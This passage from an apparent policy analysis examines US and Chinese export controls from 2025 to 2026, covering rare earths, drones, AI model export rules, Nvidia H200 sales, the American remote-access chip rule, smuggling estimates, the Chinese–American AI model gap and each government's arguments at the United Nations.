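The response was still limited. Arnold & Porter points out that China did not list the American counterparts of the biotechnology and consumer technology companies on the Pentagon's list. Both law firms infer that Beijing wanted to avoid a larger confrontation, which is plausible because it left companies such as Apple and Pfizer untouched and lost little by doing so. Alibaba and the drug services company WuXi AppTec challenged their American listings in court within weeks, but Arnold & Porter found no legal challenge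 to the Chinese measures.

### Drones and heavy machinery

In August China used an export control in a dispute about imports. The US Federal Communications Commission had restricted Chinese drones, routers and testing laboratories, and more recently advanced robots and power inverters. On 31 July, a day after senior trade officials from the two countries held a video call, the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese organisations to its list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which blocks imports linked to forced labour in Xinjiang.

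Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists the countermeasures China announced on 5 August. MOFCOM tightened controls on exports of drone-related items, components and technology to the United States. The government also opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, suspended factory inspections that Chinese certifiers had delegated to American firms, and imposed countermeasures on American testing companies and six other organisations.

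MOFCOM presented the whole package as a response to the American measures. The legal basis is less clear. Article 48 of the Export Control Law permits countermeasures against a state that abuses export controls, but the American measures restricted imports and access to the American market. If MOFCOM instead relied on its general power to protect national security and interests, almost any trade dispute could lead to export controls.

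Other additions look more like routine regulation. On 19 October MOFCOM revised its general drone controls, effective 18 November. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that the revision tightened controls on some higher-risk products, including certain autopilots, engines and long-endurance aircraft, and simplified exports of others that are now common in civilian use. Because it made some exports easier, the revision was probably not aimed purely at putting pressure on foreign buyers. The ministry also updated its controls on dredgers and introduced new ones on tunnel boring machines and walking excavators.

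These controls also broaden China's leverage. RSIS locates China's strength in raw materials and their processing, which described the mineral orders of 2023 to 2025 well. Drones and tunnelling machines are finished products, which foreign buyers may want because Chinese manufacturers make them well and cheaply. They are probably easier to replace than dysprosium, though, because a buyer can usually find another manufacturer at a higher price.

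### AI models and the sale of Manus

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the technology catalogue, which they had previously used to control TikTok's algorithm and rare earth refining. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for another 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

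The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions) that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) could need a licence, as could models with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*), although the draft names no models. The draft also covers design technology for some AI processors and memory chips.

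The draft controls would not apply to AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Chinese companies have released many of their models openly, so they could keep distributing those models. It is less clear whether releasing a new model would count as an export. If it did, the government could decide which of the largest Chinese models foreigners may download.

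The ministry called the revision routine, said it targeted no country, and cited the risk that people would use AI to write malicious code. The public consultation ended on 15 November. Four days later the United States formally abolished its own export classification for the weights, or learned parameters, of advanced AI models. BIS had created the classification in January 2025 and announced that May that it would not enforce the rule containing it. If China adopts the draft, it will control exports of large models through a type of rule that the United States issued and then abandoned.

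In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents that Chinese founders had started in China and later moved to Singapore. MOFCOM said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. This was a harder case than TikTok because Manus was already based abroad when Meta agreed to buy it, whereas ByteDance was still a Chinese company when it needed permission to transfer its algorithm. But if Manus's engineers had developed restricted technology in China, taking it to Singapore may itself have been an export that required a licence. The October draft would add some AI agents to the catalogue, but would prohibit the export only of those for sensitive uses such as defence.

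### Supply-chain investigations and informants

China also gave itself new powers over foreign companies that try to reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers. On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM issued procedures for carrying out State Council Decree 834, a regulation on the security of industrial and supply chains. CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* explains that MOFCOM may investigate foreign states that discriminate against China, and foreign companies that disrupt normal transactions with Chinese parties or otherwise harm or threaten Chinese supply chains.

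For example, if a German carmaker told its suppliers to stop using Chinese magnets because it feared another licensing delay, a Chinese magnet maker that lost orders could submit evidence of the harm and ask MOFCOM to investigate. If the ministry found that the carmaker had endangered supply-chain security, it could restrict the carmaker's trade with China, its investment there and its employees' right to enter or work in the country. It could apply the same measures to companies that the carmaker controls or helped to establish.

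These penalties resemble those of the Unreliable Entity List, which MOFCOM can use when a foreign company seriously damages a Chinese one by breaking off normal business. Under the new procedures a threat of harm may be enough, so the procedures could deter companies from diversifying, the main way for customers to escape a chokepoint. A cautious carmaker might still diversify by buying new magnets elsewhere without cancelling any Chinese contract, since the procedures target disrupted transactions.

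Two days later MOFCOM invited the public to report evasion of its controls on strategic minerals. According to CMS, reportable conduct includes shipping minerals through third countries, taking products apart to avoid licensing, and passing on controlled know-how through training, joint research or employment. The truce had suspended the broadest mineral controls, but the ministry was putting more effort into enforcing those that remained, such as the licensing of seven rare earths.

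### The terms for selling the H200

The United States kept its chip rules of 2022 to 2024 in force but applied them less strictly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the change with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January.

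Under the formula BIS adopted in 2023, the H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the level at which sales to China had faced a presumption of denial. The new policy has BIS review applications case by case if a chip's performance is below 21,000 and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, whose memory transfers 4,800, is within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B200, exceed them. The seller also may not ship more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States.

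TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must pass through the United States for independent testing. This lets American officials check what Nvidia is selling and allows the government to collect its 25 percent as an import tariff. The arrangement probably exists because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tests, volume limit and customer checks address security concerns, but the tariff does not make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military.

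Beijing also limited the trade. In mid-January Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not allowed into the country, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. Officials most likely wanted to preserve demand for chips from Huawei and other domestic manufacturers while letting leading AI companies buy what they could not get at home. China has long demanded that the United States lift its chip controls, but Xi's goal of self-reliance gives it a reason not to buy everything Washington permits.

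### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power over the internet from data centres in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power in this way was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in a third country could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that BIS would not have allowed to buy them.

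The Commerce Department was already trying to close other gaps. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that MOFCOM objected on 4 June to an American move against "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry. In November BIS addressed rented computing power with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, before officials had considered public comments.

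The new rule controls the chips rather than the rental service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and according to Morrison Foerster it also covers a data centre that begins serving such customers after receiving its chips.

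BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 760 H200s, at roughly 15,800 units each, would reach that level, which is a small cluster for training large models. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it based R1. The H800 has the same rating as the H200, so that cluster totaled about 32 million units, well over twice the threshold.

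Operators can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading chips across several buildings. Suppose a Japanese company rents 500 H200s in each of its two data centres to a Chinese AI developer. Each site provides about 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold. If the company links the sites so that they share work and data as a single system, BIS adds them together, and the total of 15.8 million exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

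As with chip sales, a customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The remote-access rule applies even if neither the customer nor its owners are on a list, so for remote access it covers far more Chinese companies than the suspended Affiliates Rule would. But an independent start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, as Manus did, would appear not to count as Chinese.

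A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert chips to China. A supplier now needs a licence to ship these chips to a Malaysian telecommunications company even if the company has no Chinese customers. Qualifying American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, but the worldwide control still applies if the provider rents too much of the data centre's capacity to Chinese companies.

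Under the rule, data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't may face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to challenge. The agency's 2009 and 2014 opinions give the operators a good argument, at least where they bought their chips legally and only rented out access. The rule also makes it harder for foundries and chip packaging companies to show that chips from certain designers are not controlled data-centre chips.

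The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it wants to align the treatment of remote access with its restrictions on physical shipments. It also discloses in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the extension of the truce in September, so officials close to the trade talks were involved in a major new chip control. They may have judged that the truce could survive the rule, or wanted something to bargain with in January, but the press release does not establish which.

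### Shenzhen and the January deadlines

When Xi visited Washington in September, before the rule appeared, the two governments agreed to extend the truce's main suspensions by only two months. ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted more time for economic talks. American officials complained that rare earth deliveries were falling short and that China was behind on its promised purchases of farm goods other than soybeans.

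Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Both leaders were warm and spoke of stable relations, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their officials had held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade six days earlier and planned talks on agriculture. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders also agreed to maintain the truce until January and to set minimum safeguards for AI. The meeting changed no tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026), and left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

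Two days before the meeting, MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the remote-access rule, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. It had announced none by early December. On 24 November it instead extended the suspension of its mineral restrictions on the United States, a concession it could easily have withdrawn.

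The nearest thing to a countermeasure came on 30 November, when MOFCOM announced controls on certain items related to legged robots from 29 December. The announcement came two weeks after the American rule, but little else connects the two. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) cites military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and says that China gave advance notice to governments with which it holds regular export control talks. It does not mention chips or the United States. Officials could have chosen the date as a signal, but it is at least as likely that they were responding to the American import restrictions on advanced robots that MOFCOM had complained about in August.

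The table shows the main measures and their next dates as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls of October 2025, including Announcement 61 | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese limits on gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite for the United States | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
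| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the American military | In force | None |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force | None |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports that strengthen Japan's military | In force | None |
| American remote-access rule | In force | 17 February 2027 for existing data centres |
| Chinese controls on legged robots | Announced | Start on 29 December 2026 |

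In its order extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had not yet considered the public comments on the rule but would do so in future rulemaking, so it could still revise the rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more before the deadline, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they do not agree on another extension, the Affiliates Rule and the Chinese controls of October 2025 could return at almost the same time. Beijing would have 17 more days to decide whether to restore its mineral restrictions.

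## How much leverage the controls have given each side

In January 2027 the United States and China may each bring back controls they suspended under the truce. A control gives a government leverage if it causes or threatens enough harm that the other government will concede something to end or avoid it. The harm is easier to measure than its effect on a negotiation, though most figures for it are outsiders' estimates.

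### Rare earths and the factories that need them

China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Its dominance of magnet making is fairly recent. Two decades ago it made only about half of the world's permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. PBS reports that China was also the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the IEA studied, with an average share of around 75 percent.

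China's licensing of seven rare earths in April 2025 tested this position. According to the IEA, China had exported 58,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2024, or about 4,800 tonnes a month. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* reports that some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production after the April order. RSIS calls the April measure a ban, but exporters could still apply for licences. Waiting for a licence was apparently enough to stop some production lines, presumably because the factories held little stock.

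The worst of the shortage was brief, since magnet exports to the European Union recovered after May 2025. Carmakers can also make up some lost production later, so a stoppage of a few weeks reduces their total output by less than they would normally produce in that time.

The effect of a mineral control is hard to isolate in trade statistics. Evenett and Fritz tested the alleged embargo of 2010 by comparing importers' shares of Chinese exports. That method would miss most of the effect of the April 2025 licensing, which applied to every destination, because shares barely change when all buyers receive less at once. It suits Announcement 46 better, because that announcement's limits on gallium, germanium and antimony applied only to the United States. Rerouting could still distort the results, since Chinese antimony that reached Texas through a Japanese trader would first appear as a sale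 to Japan. MOFCOM's appeal in June 2026 for reports of minerals shipped through third countries suggests that officials thought some were getting through, but it does not show how much. Buyers also stockpile when they expect a control, so exports rise before it and fall after it even if officials approve every licence.

In an IEA model reported in Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms*, production worth $6.5 trillion a year outside China would be at risk if China applied its rare earth controls in full, with the United States and Europe the most exposed. This is the largest figure in the debate. *Study*, a summary by the National Association of Manufacturers, an American industry lobby, attributes almost 85 percent of that total to vehicles, other transport and electronics, and as much as $3 trillion to the car industry alone.

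These figures measure exposure, so the $6.5 trillion is best read as a ceiling on losses, and the association overstates the risk when it writes that carmakers "could lose" the $3 trillion. The model measures the value of downstream production, so it presumably counts the whole price of a car that contains a few dollars' worth of dysprosium. It also assumes full enforcement, although MOFCOM's suspended order of October 2025 provided for licences as well as refusals. The actual loss would depend on how many applications the ministry refused, how long stocks lasted and how far engineers could redesign their products.

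The model is more useful for comparing minerals. Full graphite controls would put about $300 billion of production at risk, according to a Reuters report on the IEA's findings carried by Hiru News. China produces more than 90 percent of the world's processed graphite, about the same as its share of refined rare earths, but the production at risk is less than a twentieth of the figure for rare earths. Leverage therefore depends more on the value of the goods that factories could no longer make than on market share.

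### The chips Chinese developers can get

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The controls do not explain all of that difference, because American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index (Caixin Global, 2026).

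The effect of the controls is easier to see in what China can make for itself. Epoch AI, the research group behind the newsletter, compared Huawei's output of AI chips with Nvidia's. It converted each company's chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total processing performance. (The H100 began shipping in 2022.)

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
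| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but that they will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. The top of its uncertainty range is only 6 percent. These figures are based on the chips' rated specifications, and Huawei's real performance is probably lower because its software is less mature. The gap is narrower when price is taken into account. If Huawei's best chip of 2026 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, then per dollar Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power and about the same memory speed.

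Two American controls appear to account for much of Huawei's difficulty. The first is the December 2024 restriction on high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in during 2025, and another 80,000 on further smuggled memory. Half of the chips probably use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, which limits the work they are good for. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

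The second is the control on lithography machines. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Huawei also shrank the two main pieces of silicon in its chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because SMIC's larger pieces have too many defects. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese firms to produce their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

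The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is even more pessimistic about Huawei, writing that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. This looks exaggerated, because a hundred times Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's 2026 production would be 88 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output would have to grow more than sevenfold in a year for the claim to hold.

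The council also warned that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so these chips add less than 5 percent to the computing power Huawei produces in a year. Beijing's own limits on imports are part of the reason so few have entered.

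### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have relied much more on chips they were not supposed to buy. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting was generally legal until the November 2026 rule.

The Singaporean company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell chip smuggling from renting out computing power abroad. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, for at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses.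 The audit gap is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. If the 50,000 chips had been smuggled to China, they would have outnumbered all the H200s that China has received under licence.

Trade records offer a more general test. Every legal shipment from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's records and an import in China's. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have more reason to hide the goods from Malaysian officials, who might tell the Americans, than from Chinese customs. But two countries' records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, and the figures do not show which chips the servers contained. The test also misses anything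 that smugglers hid from both countries.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from different records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips, with 170 megawatts for its computers, about a ninth as much.

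No one outside China knows how much computing power the country obtains despite the American controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it requires sellers to identify their customers. The estimates agree that the amount is large, which makes the controls weaker than their text suggests. But stricter enforcement could do considerable harm to Chinese developers, who now depend on supplies that Washington can try to stop.

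### The gap between Chinese and American models

If the chip controls work, Chinese AI models should fall behind American ones. The size of the gap depends on how one measures it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. He counted from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because time had passed, and the best closed model scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

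Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier has been American. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.AI, six to seven months behind on tests of cybersecurity skill. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzes 17 sets of tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to ability, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. On Stanford's index, the top American and Chinese models differ by only 2.7 percent in performance. This is compatible with a lag of several months, since two models can have similar scores even if one came out much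 later.

All these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so the true gap between the leading American and Chinese laboratories could be wider.

The three-to-ten-month lag of Chinese models seems small for a country with a tenth of the world's new AI computing power. Smuggled and rented chips partly explain it, as does distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one. A follower also saves money by knowing which approaches have already worked. In addition, test scores don't measure how many customers a company can serve, which takes many more chips than achieving a single good score. The small gap therefore does not prove that the controls have failed. Judging them would require knowing how good Chinese models would be without them, which no measure of the gap can show.

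Tighter controls might slow Moonshot's releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If each new model is two months behind at launch, roughly as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, then with a release every six months the developer's lag grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, an average of five. With a release every twelve months, it grows from two months to fourteen, an average of eight. The average lag would be longer still if the new models also started further behind.

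This forecast comes from anonymous sources and concerns a total loss of access, which has not happened. Moonshot may also have access to chips inside China. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings according to which the company rents banned Nvidia servers there, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the new chip rule contributed. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and says the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the Commerce Department and American AI companies as clamping down at the same time. Developers may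 offset some of the chip shortage with better designs. Z.AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size.

### Speed and substitutes

Mineral controls can hurt much faster than chip controls. A factory uses up its magnets and needs more, and the 2025 stoppages came within months of the order. A developer that loses access to new chips can still use the chips it already has. DeepSeek went on training models with H800s after BIS restricted them, and such chips lose value only gradually, as newer models need more computing power. The remote-access rule is an exception, because a developer that rents its chips can lose access to them as soon as the contract ends.

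The two sides' controls also leave buyers with different substitutes. A Chinese company can use a Huawei chip, which costs more, or rent remote access to an Nvidia chip in Malaysia. A carmaker needs physical magnets, but it may be able to buy a finished component containing them from China, since MOFCOM's guidance exempts electronic components made from the magnets. This keeps the carmaker's production line running but makes it more dependent on Chinese manufacturers, who gain the business of making the part. Chinese customers who buy smuggled chips, in turn, remain tied to Nvidia's hardware and software.

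### Whether use wears a control out

RSIS argues that Chinese leverage is "self-eroding" because each restriction reminds foreign buyers, even those in countries that have no quarrel with Beijing, of their dependence and gives them a reason to pay for other suppliers. Qiao-Franco and colleagues make a similar argument about the American controls. Huawei has responded by helping Chinese firms build supply chains that sanctions cannot reach, which could leave China with a technology sector that is more capable and has less reason to resist further separation.

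Japan's experience after 2010 supports the argument about minerals, but it also suggests that erosion is slow. By 2015–19, China's share of Japanese rare earth imports had fallen to about half its earlier level. The global change has been smaller. New refineries in the United States and Malaysia reduced China's share of rare earth refining from 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, according to IEA figures in Hiru News, and the share could fall to 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects stay on schedule, which would be a slower annual decline.

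The fall since 2023 is weak evidence that the recent controls drove buyers away. Refineries take years to plan and build, so companies probably committed to these ones before April 2025. Public financing commitments for new critical mineral projects are better evidence of a reaction. They more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the G7 countries agreed in June 2026 that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60 percent of the supply of rare earths and permanent magnets. The IEA's projection suggests that this target is very ambitious if it refers to world supply. It is more attainable if it refers only to what the G7 countries buy, because China could then keep more than 60 percent of world supply by supplying its own factories.

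Investors have also put too little into refining and magnet making relative to mining. The IEA expects planned rare earth refining capacity to reach only about two-thirds of mine output by 2035, and planned magnet production only about one-third. The remaining material would have to be processed elsewhere, most likely in China. The IEA attributes the high cost and slow pace of projects outside the dominant supplier to the lack of an industrial base. For example, only a handful of companies supply key equipment for processing graphite, so a new plant may have to wait for its machines.

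China can further slow the erosion of its leverage with its ban on exporting rare earth refining and magnet technology and, if it restores them, its October 2025 controls on processing equipment. The United States protects its own chokepoint in the same way, by restricting chipmaking machines as well as chips.

In chips, there is good evidence that China is trying to build up its own equipment industry, but less evidence that it is succeeding. Rhodium Group found that the combined sales of China's five largest listed makers of front-end chipmaking equipment, the machines that build circuits on a wafer, grew at an annual rate of 30 percent or more in each of the nine quarters before December 2024. Those quarters begin at about the time of the first chip rules, so the figure doesn't show whether the rules sped up growth. China was also building many plants for older types of chip, which would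 have needed equipment even without American controls on advanced chips. Even the best Chinese toolmakers remained well behind their foreign competitors.

Geopolitechs relays a prediction that Nvidia could lose the Chinese market even if Washington later lifts the controls, because customers and programmers will have settled on domestic products. Epoch AI instead expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The heavy use of smuggled and rented chips supports Epoch AI's view for now. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028. However, Nvidia's chips are also improving, and Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up this decade.

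The American chip controls will therefore probably remain effective into the early 2030s, if BIS can enforce them. China's rare earth controls may remain effective for about as long, since even a 70 percent share of refining would leave many foreign factories dependent on Chinese supply. China's controls are also easier to enforce, because customs officers can stop magnets at a Chinese port, whereas BIS has to track chips through several other countries.

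### What won the concessions of 2025

The sequence of events in 2025 suggests that China's rare earth controls gave it leverage. Carmakers ran short of rare earths after April, and in June American officials agreed to lift restrictions, including those on chip design software, in a deal under which China would approve export licences. In November the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October controls.

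The negotiation covered several issues at once, so trade data cannot show which of them moved either government. Tariffs had reached 125 percent on each side, which hurt importers and exporters in both countries regardless of what happened to magnets. The United States also wanted soybean purchases and action on fentanyl, which gave its negotiators reasons to settle unrelated to rare earths. China's reason for suspending its October controls is equally unclear. Trump had threatened a further tariff and software controls, and either threat, or the offer to suspend the Affiliates Rule, might have been enough.

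The measures Washington gave up were new. The software restrictions were weeks old when it agreed to lift them, and the Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks. Officials may find it easy to give up a measure they introduced shortly before a negotiation, perhaps partly to bargain with. The chip rules of 2022 to 2024 survived both deals. The United States relaxed its policy on the H200 soon after the truce, but Nvidia had lobbied for sales to China, and the government was to share in the proceeds. Fear of a magnet shortage may have contributed, but the public record does not show how much.

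Japan is a somewhat cleaner test of China's leverage, because China's 2026 dual-use restrictions on Japan were not part of a tariff war. Almost six months after the first restrictions, MOFCOM was still complaining that Japan had not corrected its conduct. The restrictions were aimed mainly at military buyers, so they put less pressure on Japan than a general cutoff would have. Japan had also spent years reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

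Washington issued the remote-access rule in November 2026, less than two months before China could restore its October controls. American officials evidently did not think the threat of those controls was reason enough to hold back a major new chip restriction. Beijing did not respond by restoring its mineral limits on the United States.

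## What Beijing and Washington say about each other's controls

Each government defends its own export controls as security measures and condemns the other's as economic coercion. Neither objects to export controls in general, so each has to explain why its own are different. Readers can check most of these explanations against what the controls cover and how officials have used them.

### China's case against American controls

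*China's Export Controls*, a white paper that the State Council Information Office published in December 2021, is the fullest statement of the Chinese position. The office accepts export controls as "a standard international practice" and acknowledges that China drew on foreign experience in building its own. It objects to their abuse through discriminatory restrictions, double standards on non-proliferation and the use of multilateral groups to shut countries out. It holds that controls should not obstruct other countries' peaceful use of technology, normal trade or the smooth running of supply chains. It bases this view on the treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which combine a duty not to spread weapons with a right to peaceful use.

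The white paper strongly criticised unilateral controls but did not promise to avoid them. It required only that they be "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory", and Beijing describes its own controls in much the same terms. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie reasonably inferred from the criticism that China's regime was unlikely to become as expansive as the American one. Eighteen months later, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, the first in a series of unilateral mineral controls.

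China had already taken the argument to the United Nations. A General Assembly committee "narrowly" approved China's draft resolution on peaceful uses, with 75 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2021, five days before the white paper came out, by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021). Fewer than half of the 163 participating states voted for the resolution, but it passed because abstentions don't count towards the result.

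The UN General Assembly adopted further versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026. In the 2024 version, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, it noted with concern "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes, especially to developing countries. It urged states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. The text names no country and does not define "undue", and Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

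The Assembly adopted the 2024 version of the resolution on 2 December, the day the United States issued its third package of chip rules. The next day MOFCOM issued Announcement 46, under which it would normally refuse to let an American company buy Chinese gallium even for a peaceful purpose such as making phone chargers. The resolution contains no exception for retaliation, though China could argue that it was responding to an American restriction and that the resolution is mainly about developing countries.

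The fourth version passed on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it had passed by a large vote, though Xinhua reported no figures. Guo warned against abusing export controls to build a technological "iron curtain" and said the technology gap between rich and poor countries was widening as AI advanced. Seven weeks earlier, China had published its own draft controls on exports of large AI models, although the draft exempts technology that is already public.

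### The complaint at the WTO

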